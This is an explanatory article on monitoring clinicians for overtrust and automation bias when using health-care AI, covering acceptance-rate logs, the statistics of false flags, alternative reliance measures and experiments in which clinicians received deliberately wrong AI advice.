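# Monitoring clinicians for overtrust in high-risk health care AI, and responding with reminders or retraining

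## What is monitored, and why constant acceptance causes concern

Hospitals, medical practices and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that mark suspicious areas on scans, score a patient's risk of sepsis, propose drugs and draft letters. In most of these uses, a person still decides. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to reviewer, with the doctor or nurse reading the system's output and accepting, rejecting or revising it. Software can record each of these decisions, so both the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) and the vendor that sells it can see how often a given clinician accepts its output. Some people who build or study these systems want to use such records to find clinicians who trust AI too much, and then remind or retrain them.

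Suppose a family doctor answers patients' emails using drafts written by an AI assistant, a setting borrowed from a hypothetical example in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024). Over one winter, she sends 400 drafts in a row without changing a word. Her acceptance rate, the share of the system's recommendations that she adopts unchanged, is 100%.

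The drafts may simply have been good. Accepting an accurate system's answer is often right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees read images with AI help, and their first diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 cases. They switched to the system's answer in 395 of these cases and were right 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.7% in the 104 cases where they rejected it.

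The doctor may also be reading every draft against the patient's notes and finding nothing to correct. Or she may have stopped reading them in November, which Hunter and colleagues think is a real temptation given the pace of the work. The log would hold the same 400 entries either way. The explanations can also overlap, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. This does no harm while the drafts are right, but AHRQ warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it does make.

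An unbroken run of acceptances is at least unusual. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, meaning they rejected or changed the system's advice. The rates ranged from 12% to 38%. This is a weak comparison, because alerts differ from email drafts and clinicians dismiss many alerts because they are tired of false alarms. It is only a reason to look at the doctor's work.

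### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Overtrust is trust in an AI system beyond what its accuracy on the task justifies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Logs record only behaviour, so a deployer that flags a clinician for overtrust based on her clicks is inferring her attitude.

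Over-reliance happens on a particular case. Raees and Papangelis use the word to mean accepting incorrect advice. Hunter and colleagues define it more strictly, as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. If a clinician accepts the system's misreading of a scan that they would have misread anyway, only the first definition counts it as over-reliance. The stricter definition is better for monitoring individuals because it identifies the harm that came from deferring to the system. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that was better than the clinician's own judgment.

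To count either, an observer needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases this way:

| First decision | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct reliance on the AI |
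| Wrong | Right | Keeps the decision | Under-reliance |

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) applied a count of this kind to 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images once alone and once with AI support. It measured automation bias at 7%, counting only cases where wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgment. Nobody could compute such a figure for the email doctor, because she never writes her own reply first and her 400 cases therefore contain no independent judgments.

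Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who formally define it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Writers disagree on how automation bias relates to trust. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) treats it as one form of overtrust. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, written for National Health Service staff, names time pressure and lack of confidence in the clinical task as possible causes. If that is right, a rushed doctor can still show automation bias even if she already knows what a course on the limits of AI would teach her.

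The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases; 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes mammogram readers who took the absence of computer prompts as reassurance that a woman needed no further examination. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal.

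An acceptance rate covers only the recommendations that a system issues, so monitoring it can miss errors of omission. If the software misses a tumour and marks nothing, the log of accepted marks has no entry for that scan. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with faulty prescribing alerts, participants made 13.5% more errors of omission than of commission, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the test conditions.

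### What accepting means in different systems

In plain terms, a health care AI system is high-risk when a wrong output that nobody catches can seriously harm a patient. Much depends on what stands between the output and the patient. Health Education England gives the example of software that moves likely serious scans to the front of the queue: the direct risk is low because a human expert will read every image anyway. The risk grows if staff under pressure begin to treat the scans without a mark as safe. (European law attaches duties of human oversight to its own class of high-risk systems, as *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health care facilities, sets out.)

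A clinician reading images accepts the system's finding by signing a report that agrees with it. The acceptance rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. The ear study found a rate of 79.2%, counting only cases where the clinician's first diagnosis had differed from the system's. It excluded the other 801 of its 1,300 assessments, in which clinician and system had agreed from the start. A hospital that compared only final reports with AI output would count most of those as acceptances too, and would get a higher rate for the same clinicians doing the same work.

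A risk score is harder to accept or reject because it is only a number. The log instead records how a nurse responds to an alert, for example by ordering tests for sepsis or dismissing the message. If she clicks "acknowledge", she may have agreed with the alert or only wanted to close the window.

Agreement with a treatment recommendation doesn't show whether the advice changed the treatment. In *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, physicians' choices agreed with the system's recommendation in 87.8% of cases, while treatment changed in 68.9%. Either figure could appear on a dashboard as "acceptance". Clinicians also accept advice in part, for instance by prescribing the recommended drug at a different dose. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls this negotiating, and a log with only yes and no options will record it incorrectly.

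Clinicians accept a drafted message or clinical note by sending or signing it unchanged. A single click accepts every statement in the text, and correcting a comma counts as a change just as correcting a dose does. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) cautions that standard monitoring measures "do not translate cleanly" to tools that generate text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes uncritical acceptance more likely, though this has not yet been tested directly.

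In an insurer's coverage review, the system may advise that a patient no longer needs a hospital bed, and a clinician employed by the insurer lets that conclusion stand. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe how this goes wrong when the algorithm has no information about a patient's home. It sends home a patient who cannot walk on level ground, although his building has stairs at the entrance and more inside. They also cite a lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare over an algorithm that allegedly kept choosing the cheapest discharge plan. They worry more about systems so opaque that no clinician could assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available. Even a conscientious reviewer who accepts such a recommendation is letting the system decide. An insurer that saves money on denials also has little incentive to flag a reviewer who accepts every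 denial.

Monitoring clinicians for overtrust only works if a clinician signs off on the AI's output, and some newer systems skip that step. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports on a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, despite objections from physician associations that this removes human oversight.

### From the log to retraining

The proposed sequence begins with a record of, at minimum, the AI's recommendation and what the clinician did. Health Education England reports a fuller version that staff suggested in interviews, in which the clinician records an opinion before seeing the AI output and the system then stores that opinion, the output and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends the same record, so that reviewers can examine decisions that changed from correct to incorrect as well as those that changed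 from incorrect to correct. The extra step takes time, and the interviewees wanted it automated as far as possible.

The deployer or vendor then computes a measure for each clinician. The acceptance rate is the easiest to compute because nobody has to establish which recommendations were right. Comparisons between clinicians still need care, because a radiologist's rate may reflect the hospital as much as the radiologist. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for imaging AI, found that agreement between humans and AI followed different patterns at different sites.

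A flag marks a clinician whose pattern of use suggests overtrust. There is little published guidance on where to set the threshold. Censinet, a vendor, suggests on its website that override rates below 5% could indicate automation bias. This is a crude rule for individuals, because if a system is wrong 3% of the time, a clinician who catches every error and overrides nothing else will fall below the threshold. Hunter and colleagues would instead flag clinicians who fail to catch a planted error, which is a wrong output deliberately inserted as a test.

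A flagged clinician first receives a reminder notice that describes the pattern and asks for independent review of AI output. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a light warning like this and escalating only if the behaviour continues. Their next step is a "Reliance Safety Course" that teaches habits such as using checklists and guided reflection. Under mandatory retraining, the clinician must complete such a course, in some versions before using the system again. If many people fail, Hunter and colleagues suspect that the problem lies with the organisation rather than its staff, and suggest adding fail-safes to the decision process or, at the extreme, removing the AI. These measures are a proposal, which includes a trial design. AHRQ advises hospitals to monitor how AI tools perform and to train clinicians in their use, but does not suggest scoring individual clinicians.

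Vendors have access to similar data, and at least one reviews it. At a Dallas conference in September 2025, Ruben Amarasingham, chief executive of Pieces Technologies, said that his company examines the acceptance rate of its recommendations with clients, looking for patterns that suggest users accept them without thought. He said a rate of 100% is "probably not ideal". MedCity News' *How Are Healthcare Leaders Tackling Automation Bias?* reported the remarks that October, along with his view that vendors have a responsibility to monitor their users for automation bias. In the article, he named no threshold and did not mention reminders or retraining.

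Amarasingham has a commercial stake, since Pieces sells AI-written progress notes and discharge summaries. Smarter Technologies, which bought Pieces soon after the panel, puts the total at more than 10 million documents. His remark is somewhat more credible because it contradicts the simplest sales pitch, that high acceptance proves quality. But a vendor can also sell monitoring as a feature, and monitoring shifts attention from the errors in a draft to the clinician who failed to catch them.

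Pieces had claimed that its drafts had a "critical hallucination rate", the rate of serious fabrications, of less than 0.001%. The Texas attorney general's office alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without a payment. A deployer cannot interpret a clinician's 100% acceptance rate without knowing the AI error rate, the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, and it has good reason to measure that rate itself before questioning the clinician.

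## What an acceptance rate can and cannot prove

A clinician overrides an AI recommendation in two situations: the recommendation is wrong and she catches the error, or it is right and she rejects it anyway. Let e stand for the AI error rate, d for the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that she catches) and f for the share of correct recommendations that she rejects. In any one case, she has a probability of e·d of overriding a wrong recommendation and (1 − e)·f of overriding a correct one. Subtracting both from 1 gives her chance of overriding nothing. If the cases are independent of one another, her chance of making no override in n cases is

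[1 − e·d − (1 − e)·f]ⁿ

If a clinician never checks the system's output, d and f are both zero and the acceptance rate is 100%, however bad the system is. A perfect acceptance record is therefore strong evidence of not checking only if clinicians who do check rarely have one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system is wrong in 2% of cases, and that a vigilant clinician catches 70% of its errors and never rejects good advice. She would override 1.4% of recommendations on average, and would have a 24% chance (0.986^100) of overriding none in 100 cases. Even a clinician who caught every error would have a 13% chance of accepting all 100 recommendations, because the system might make no errors in those cases.

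### How many flags would be false

The probability that a clinician with a perfect record never checks also depends on how common non-checkers are. If 10% of clinicians never check, a hospital group with 500 clinicians has 50 non-checkers, all with perfect records. About 110 of the 450 vigilant clinicians (24%) also have perfect records. A rule that flags every perfect record would therefore flag about 160 people, and only 31% of them would be non-checkers. That is about three times the 10% rate among all clinicians, but more than two-thirds of the flags would still be false.

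The rule wrongly flags more vigilant clinicians when the AI is more accurate. If the AI's error rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, a vigilant clinician has a 70% chance of accepting its output in all 100 cases. The rule then flags about 317 vigilant clinicians along with the 50 who never check, and the chance that a flagged clinician never checks falls to 14%. Ruben Amarasingham's suspicion of 100% acceptance rates, which he voiced in MedCity News, is therefore well founded only if the AI errs often.

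The rule becomes more accurate with more cases. At the 2% error rate, a vigilant clinician's chance of accepting every output drops below 5% after about 213 cases. The rule would then flag about 22 vigilant clinicians along with the 50 non-checkers, so 69% of the flags would be right. At a 0.5% error rate, the chance drops below 5% only after about 855 cases. The family doctor who sent 400 AI drafts without changing a word would look very suspicious if 2% of the drafts contained errors, because a vigilant doctor would do this only 0.4% of the time. If 0.5% contained errors, a vigilant doctor would do it 25% of the time.

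Repeated checks undo some of the benefit of a long record. If a deployer checks each new batch of 100 cases and flags any perfect batch, the vigilant clinician has a 24% chance of being flagged each time. After 12 batches, she has about a 97% chance of having been flagged at least once.

So far, f has been zero. If the vigilant clinician also rejects 1% of correct recommendations, her chance of a perfect record over 100 cases falls from 24% to 9%. Her mistakes protect her from the flag just as well as her good catches do. A doctor who catches no errors at all but rewords 3% of the sound drafts has only a 5% chance of a perfect record, so the rule would nearly always miss her. (A clinician who knew about the rule could get the same protection by overriding occasionally for no other reason.)

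Dividing clinicians into vigilant ones and non-checkers is also a simplification. Someone who catches only 30% of errors has a 55% chance of accepting every recommendation over 100 cases, which is too close to the vigilant clinician's 24% to identify her. A clinician's detection rate can change over time. If vigilance fades when a system rarely errs, as AHRQ warns, clinicians may check least where their acceptance records provide the least evidence of whether they check.

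### What else changes the rate

The calculation gives every clinician the same AI error rate, but the rate varies with the patients they see. Suppose that a system's errors all occur in patients with pacemakers. A doctor who sees no such patients gets no wrong advice and will have a perfect record however carefully she checks. A speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* warns that AI can repeat one error across many patients before anyone recognises it, which makes this kind of clustering plausible. Case difficulty also varies between clinicians, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support in industrial work, cites earlier research that links harder tasks with stronger over-reliance. A specialist who takes the difficult referrals may therefore receive more wrong advice and also find it harder to resist.

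The clinician can even affect the AI's error rate. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound AI. The system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are far too few to measure anyone's skill, but the view and the pressure of the probe determine the image the system receives, so technique can affect its accuracy. If an operator's careful scanning cuts the AI error rate from 2% to 0.5%, her chance of a perfect record, and so of a flag, rises from 24% to 70%.

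The acceptance rate is nearly useless when a clinician has handled few cases. Over 20 cases, the vigilant clinician has a 75% chance of accepting every AI recommendation, so a record with no overrides raises the probability of overtrust only from 10% to 13%. A single override in those 20 cases also moves the override rate from zero to 5%.

If a clinician has decided before the advice appears, the log may count an acceptance even though the advice had no effect.

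Hospital decisions often pass through several people, and the log may list the result under whoever clicked last. Suppose a junior doctor reviews the system's output first and catches 70% of the errors, so that 0.6% of the outputs reaching the senior doctor are wrong instead of 2%. If the senior doctor also catches 70% of the errors she sees and accepts the rest of the outputs, she has a 66% chance of accepting all of 100 outputs, compared with 24% if she worked alone. She would be more likely to be flagged for overtrust because her junior colleague is careful.

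Physicians are also more likely to use an output when the system shows clear confidence information, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. A software update that adds a confidence score could therefore raise acceptance across a department without changing how carefully clinicians check the outputs.

### Where the 5% threshold comes from

Censinet, the vendor that published the 5% threshold for override rates, applies it generally in the main text of its page, but a table further down limits it to "complex tasks", which the page does not define. Both versions cite the same numbered reference, apparently *The Physician AI Handbook*. Censinet describes no study behind the number, and there appears to be no published research comparing how many errors clinicians above and below 5% missed. The company also sells software that logs and charts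 overrides, so it has a commercial interest in thresholds that require such software.

A clinician who catches 70% of errors and rejects no good advice averages a 5% override rate only if the AI is wrong more than 7% of the time. Censinet says elsewhere on the page that AI recommendations can be wrong 10–20% of the time in high-stakes situations. At a 10% error rate, this clinician would override 7% of recommendations on average but would still fall below the 5% threshold by chance in 16% of 100-case batches. At the 2% error rate used above, she would fall below it in 99% of batches, so the rule would flag about 444 of the 450 vigilant clinicians in the hospital group.

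A threshold based on the system's accuracy would be better but still inadequate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* notes that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate, and may instead call reliance excessive when a person's acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy. By that standard, the vigilant clinician relies too much, because on average she accepts 98.6% of recommendations from a system that is right 98% of the time. The same would be true of anyone who accepts every correct recommendation and even a few incorrect ones.

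Under another definition, reliance is excessive if a clinician accepts wrong advice at a higher rate than correct advice. A clinician who never checks passes this test because she accepts 100% of both. She passes a stricter version for the same reason. That version compares wrong advice that she would have improved on alone with correct advice that she needed. The size of the gap between the two rates is more useful than which rate is higher. The gap is 70 percentage points for the vigilant clinician, who accepts all the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and zero for the clinician who never checks.

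### Better measures and the data they need

A deployer can measure that gap only if it knows which advice was wrong. Other measures need a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, or of how she reviewed the output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers the most complete measure, which separates following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases.

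| Measure | Data the deployer needs |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of advice later shown wrong | AI output, final decision and the correct answer, including for cases where nobody objected |
| Change from a recorded first opinion | Opinion before the advice, AI output and final decision; also the correct answer, to judge whether a change helped |
| Review time adjusted for difficulty | Time stamps or viewing activity, and a measure of how hard each case was |
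| Reliance loss and discrimination loss (Guo and colleagues) | Case details, first opinion, AI output, final decision, the correct answer and a score for each possible outcome |

The rate at which clinicians accept advice later shown to be wrong is the measure closest to the harm monitoring is meant to prevent. Its main weakness is that there are few wrong recommendations to count. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, 100 cases contain about two wrong recommendations, and a clinician who normally catches 70% of errors will miss both 9% of the time. Collecting 30 wrong recommendations takes about 1,500 cases. If she catches 21 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate is still about 52% to 83%.

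Finding out which advice was wrong is also hard. The thyroid review explains that surgery gives a reliable answer only for the nodules that surgeons remove, and doctors choose those because they already looked suspicious. If the AI wrongly calls a nodule benign and the doctor agrees, the patient may never have the operation that would reveal the error. A deployer could reduce the problem by sending a random sample of accepted cases to a second expert who has not seen the AI output, though this takes expert time. When a patient is harmed, many health care settings have no consistent way to connect the event to a particular AI system, according to the speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation.

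Even a confirmed error does not prove over-reliance in Hunter and colleagues' strict sense, because the clinician might have made the same mistake without the AI. They point out that many existing measures do not account for this. They propose planting errors in the AI's advice, which gives a stronger signal because the tester knows in advance that the advice is wrong.

Comparing a clinician's final choice with a recorded first opinion helps show whether the AI changed that choice, which an acceptance rate alone cannot show. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians chose again as they saw results from a simulated clinical trial, then predictions from a simulated machine learning model, then information about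 the model's quality. The trial always favoured the same treatment. When the model disagreed with the trial, most physicians moved towards the model's preferred treatment, often before reading anything about how the model was trained or tested. They rated the model as more reliable after reading this information, but most could not describe the testing.

Hussain and colleagues interpret the shift as a tendency towards automation bias, but a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. Eight of the 12 patients would not have qualified for the trial, which gave the physicians a reason to look for other evidence. In four of those eight cases, the model's training data included no similar patients either, so deferring to it is harder to defend. A log of first and final opinions would show how far the physicians moved in each case, but someone would still have to judge whether they should have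 moved.

Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this method, in which participants answer first and then see the advice. But 20 of the 22 also used novices, so the method has had little testing with experienced professionals. A hurried doctor might also type a careless first opinion just to unlock the AI output, and later agreement with the AI would then look like a change of mind.

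**Review time** can show that a clinician isn't checking the AI's advice, even when all of the advice was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that little verification combined with high reliance may signal over-reliance even when standard measures look fine. Its example is tracking whether users click on the sources behind a chatbot's answer. For the family doctor, a deployer could track whether she opened the patient's notes and how long each draft stayed on her screen before she sent it. Nobody can read a 300-word draft in two seconds, so if she spent two seconds on each draft all winter, that would be much stronger evidence of overtrust than her 400 acceptances.

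Most review times are hard to interpret. An experienced radiologist may need ten seconds for a normal scan where a trainee needs a minute, and a clinician who studied the notes before opening the AI output will seem to have rushed. A long review may only reflect an interruption. The deployer should therefore compare a clinician's times with those of colleagues of similar experience on similar cases, rather than set a fixed minimum, which would mostly flag clinicians with easy cases. Even after this adjustment, a sufficient review time shows only that the clinician had the opportunity to check the AI output.

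### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues count reliance only where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between. They define the reliance level as the probability that she adopts the AI's answer in such a case:

γ = Pr(a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ)

Here a is her final decision, yᴬᴵ is the AI's answer and yᴴ is her earlier answer. Her γ is compared with that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees both answers and the case details and always picks the answer more likely to score well. She over-relies if her γ is higher than the ideal decision-maker's.

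Her total loss is the ideal score minus her own, and it has two parts. Reliance loss is what anyone with her γ would lose, even if they followed the AI in the best possible cases. Discrimination loss is the rest, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a radiologist and an AI system disagree on 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right about each scan. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 clear scans but only 25% of the 40 blurred ones. Always following the AI gives 64 correct answers, and always following the radiologist gives 36. The ideal is to follow the AI on every clear scan and the radiologist on every blurred one, which gives 84.

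| How the radiologist decides | Follows AI on clear scans | Follows AI on blurred scans | Correct answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal choice | 60 | 0 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Right frequency, some wrong cases | 50 | 10 | 71 | 0 | 13 |
| Too often, best cases | 60 | 20 | 74 | 10 | 0 |
| Never overrides | 60 | 40 | 64 | 20 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two opinions, compared with using the better one alone. In this example that gain is 20 correct answers, so the reliance loss of 10 becomes 0.5. The radiologist with 71 correct answers follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, so her acceptance rate would not reveal a problem, even though she does worse than the radiologist who follows it too often.

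How a deployer should respond to a flag depends on whether people accept the AI's advice too often or accept it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance less than accepting its answers on the wrong questions did. Telling them to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail.

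Their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews gives a reason not to assume that more overrides are better. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that always accepting its answer would have beaten their average performance under every type of explanation. Neither experiment involved clinicians, though. A specialist may know things about a patient that the AI does not, in which case her own opinion adds more.

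The measure is limited for the clinicians whom an acceptance flag singles out. A clinician who never overrides the AI does not choose between cases, so her discrimination loss is zero by definition and all of her loss counts as reliance loss. The calculation can show how much loss results from always accepting the advice, but not whether she could tell good advice from bad if she tried.

The method also requires data that few hospitals have. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined experiment of 4,000 decisions, 20 from each of 200 people, all with known outcomes. They warn that the ideal score is easy to overestimate from limited data because real cases are rarely identical, and they calculate upper and lower bounds for it. A hospital would also have to put a number on each kind of mistake, for instance by deciding how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. Clinicians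 could reasonably disagree about that number, and changing it could change who appears to over-rely on the AI.

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to measure one person. By the time each clinician had seen two wrong recommendations, the hospital group with 500 clinicians would have seen about 1,000. If reviewers could identify those wrong recommendations, the group could estimate its overall detection rate to within about 3 percentage points, but it would still know almost nothing about any one clinician's rate. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a method for measuring how companies take up AI, limits such monitoring to groups. Young argues that scoring individuals would turn the method into surveillance and damage the trust that honest usage data depends on. He also publishes his thresholds and labels them unvalidated.

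## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong AI advice

Hospital logs rarely show which AI recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong, so they can count how often clinicians follow it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the usual benchmark, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

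Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted that the experiment included no comparison with readings made without AI, so these drops do not measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

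Other imaging studies did include unaided readings. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, radiologists made 2,760 decisions and the AI was right 73% of the time. The radiologists were correct 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, they were still correct slightly more often with the AI (65%) than without it (61%). When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time, so pressing them to override it more often could easily have made them less accurate.

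An AI system can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which 10 breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time.

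*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested false positives, in which the AI marked a harmless feature of a brain artery as a possible aneurysm. Nine readers each examined 20 scans, about half with such a false finding. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

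### Physicians who saw the outcomes and still followed the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians stop following a bad system once they see what happens to their patients. In two experiments with 223 physicians, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless.

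For each patient, the physician read the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

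| | Drug works equally for all | Drug works for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. Part of the reason may be that they gave it to most of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only six or seven untreated on average. With so few untreated patients, it was harder to notice that patients recovered just as well without the drug.

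In the second experiment, physicians who went against the AI's label by giving the drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients also tended to rate it as more effective for those patients (a correlation of 0.57). On a dashboard, these physicians would have looked the most independent of the AI, but their ratings of the drug tended to be less accurate.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, probably assumed that someone had validated the system, and were trained to follow established protocols. This defence is weaker for the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

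It is less clear that attributing the labels to an AI contributed much to the result. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among internet volunteers, in a version of the task that did not attribute the labels to an AI. Neither new experiment included a comparison group that received the labels from another source.

### Wrong advice from language models

There is still little evidence on how clinicians respond to errors by language models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians received a model's list of possible diagnoses for patients with rare blood diseases. The lists made less experienced physicians more accurate but did not help specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased. Training may not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial in which physicians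 who had already taken a course in AI use still reasoned less accurately when a model's suggestions contained deliberate errors.

Some of these studies define automation bias broadly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, gave trainee doctors wrong risk estimates along with a written AI interpretation. It counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong one as automation bias, including any matching mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

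Physicians can also underuse a good model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure either.

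*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and notes that most randomised studies of language models use written cases. Its own experiment gave physicians spoken suggestions during a simulated consultation. It also reports a sign of over-reliance.

### Is overtrust a lasting trait?

Flagging individual clinicians makes most sense if the same ones keep accepting wrong advice. If most clinicians would accept wrong advice when a case is hard or the output takes a long time to check, retraining one of them does little for the other clinicians' patients.

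In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other physicians diagnosed far less accurately when the advice was wrong, and the supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy.

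Individual results seemed to vary widely. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Gaube and colleagues call the first group "susceptible" and the second "critical", which makes them sound like two kinds of doctor.

Two cases per person are too few to support that distinction. The radiologists were wrong on about half of the cases with wrong advice, so if all of them had been equally susceptible, chance would have put about 25% in each group. Radiologists who got one case wrong had a 55% chance of getting the other wrong, compared with 44% for those who got the first one right. For the other physicians, the figures were 67% and 54%. These gaps may reflect modest lasting differences between people, but they are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

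The scores in the mammography benchmark also offer little sign of a distinct overtrusting type. If every very experienced radiologist had the same 45.5% chance of grading a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, their scores on 12 images would still have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 14 percentage points. The actual figure was 9. For inexperienced radiologists, the expected figure was about 12 points and the actual figure was 14. This does not prove that the radiologists within each group were alike, because chance would produce somewhat less spread if some images were harder than others.

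Vinas and colleagues found larger differences between physicians than chance would produce. The share of "low sensitivity" patients whom each physician treated had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, compared with about 9 expected by chance. However, these differences may have little to do with trust in AI. Some physicians may be more willing to try an unproven drug, and others may have kept treating because their early patients happened to recover.

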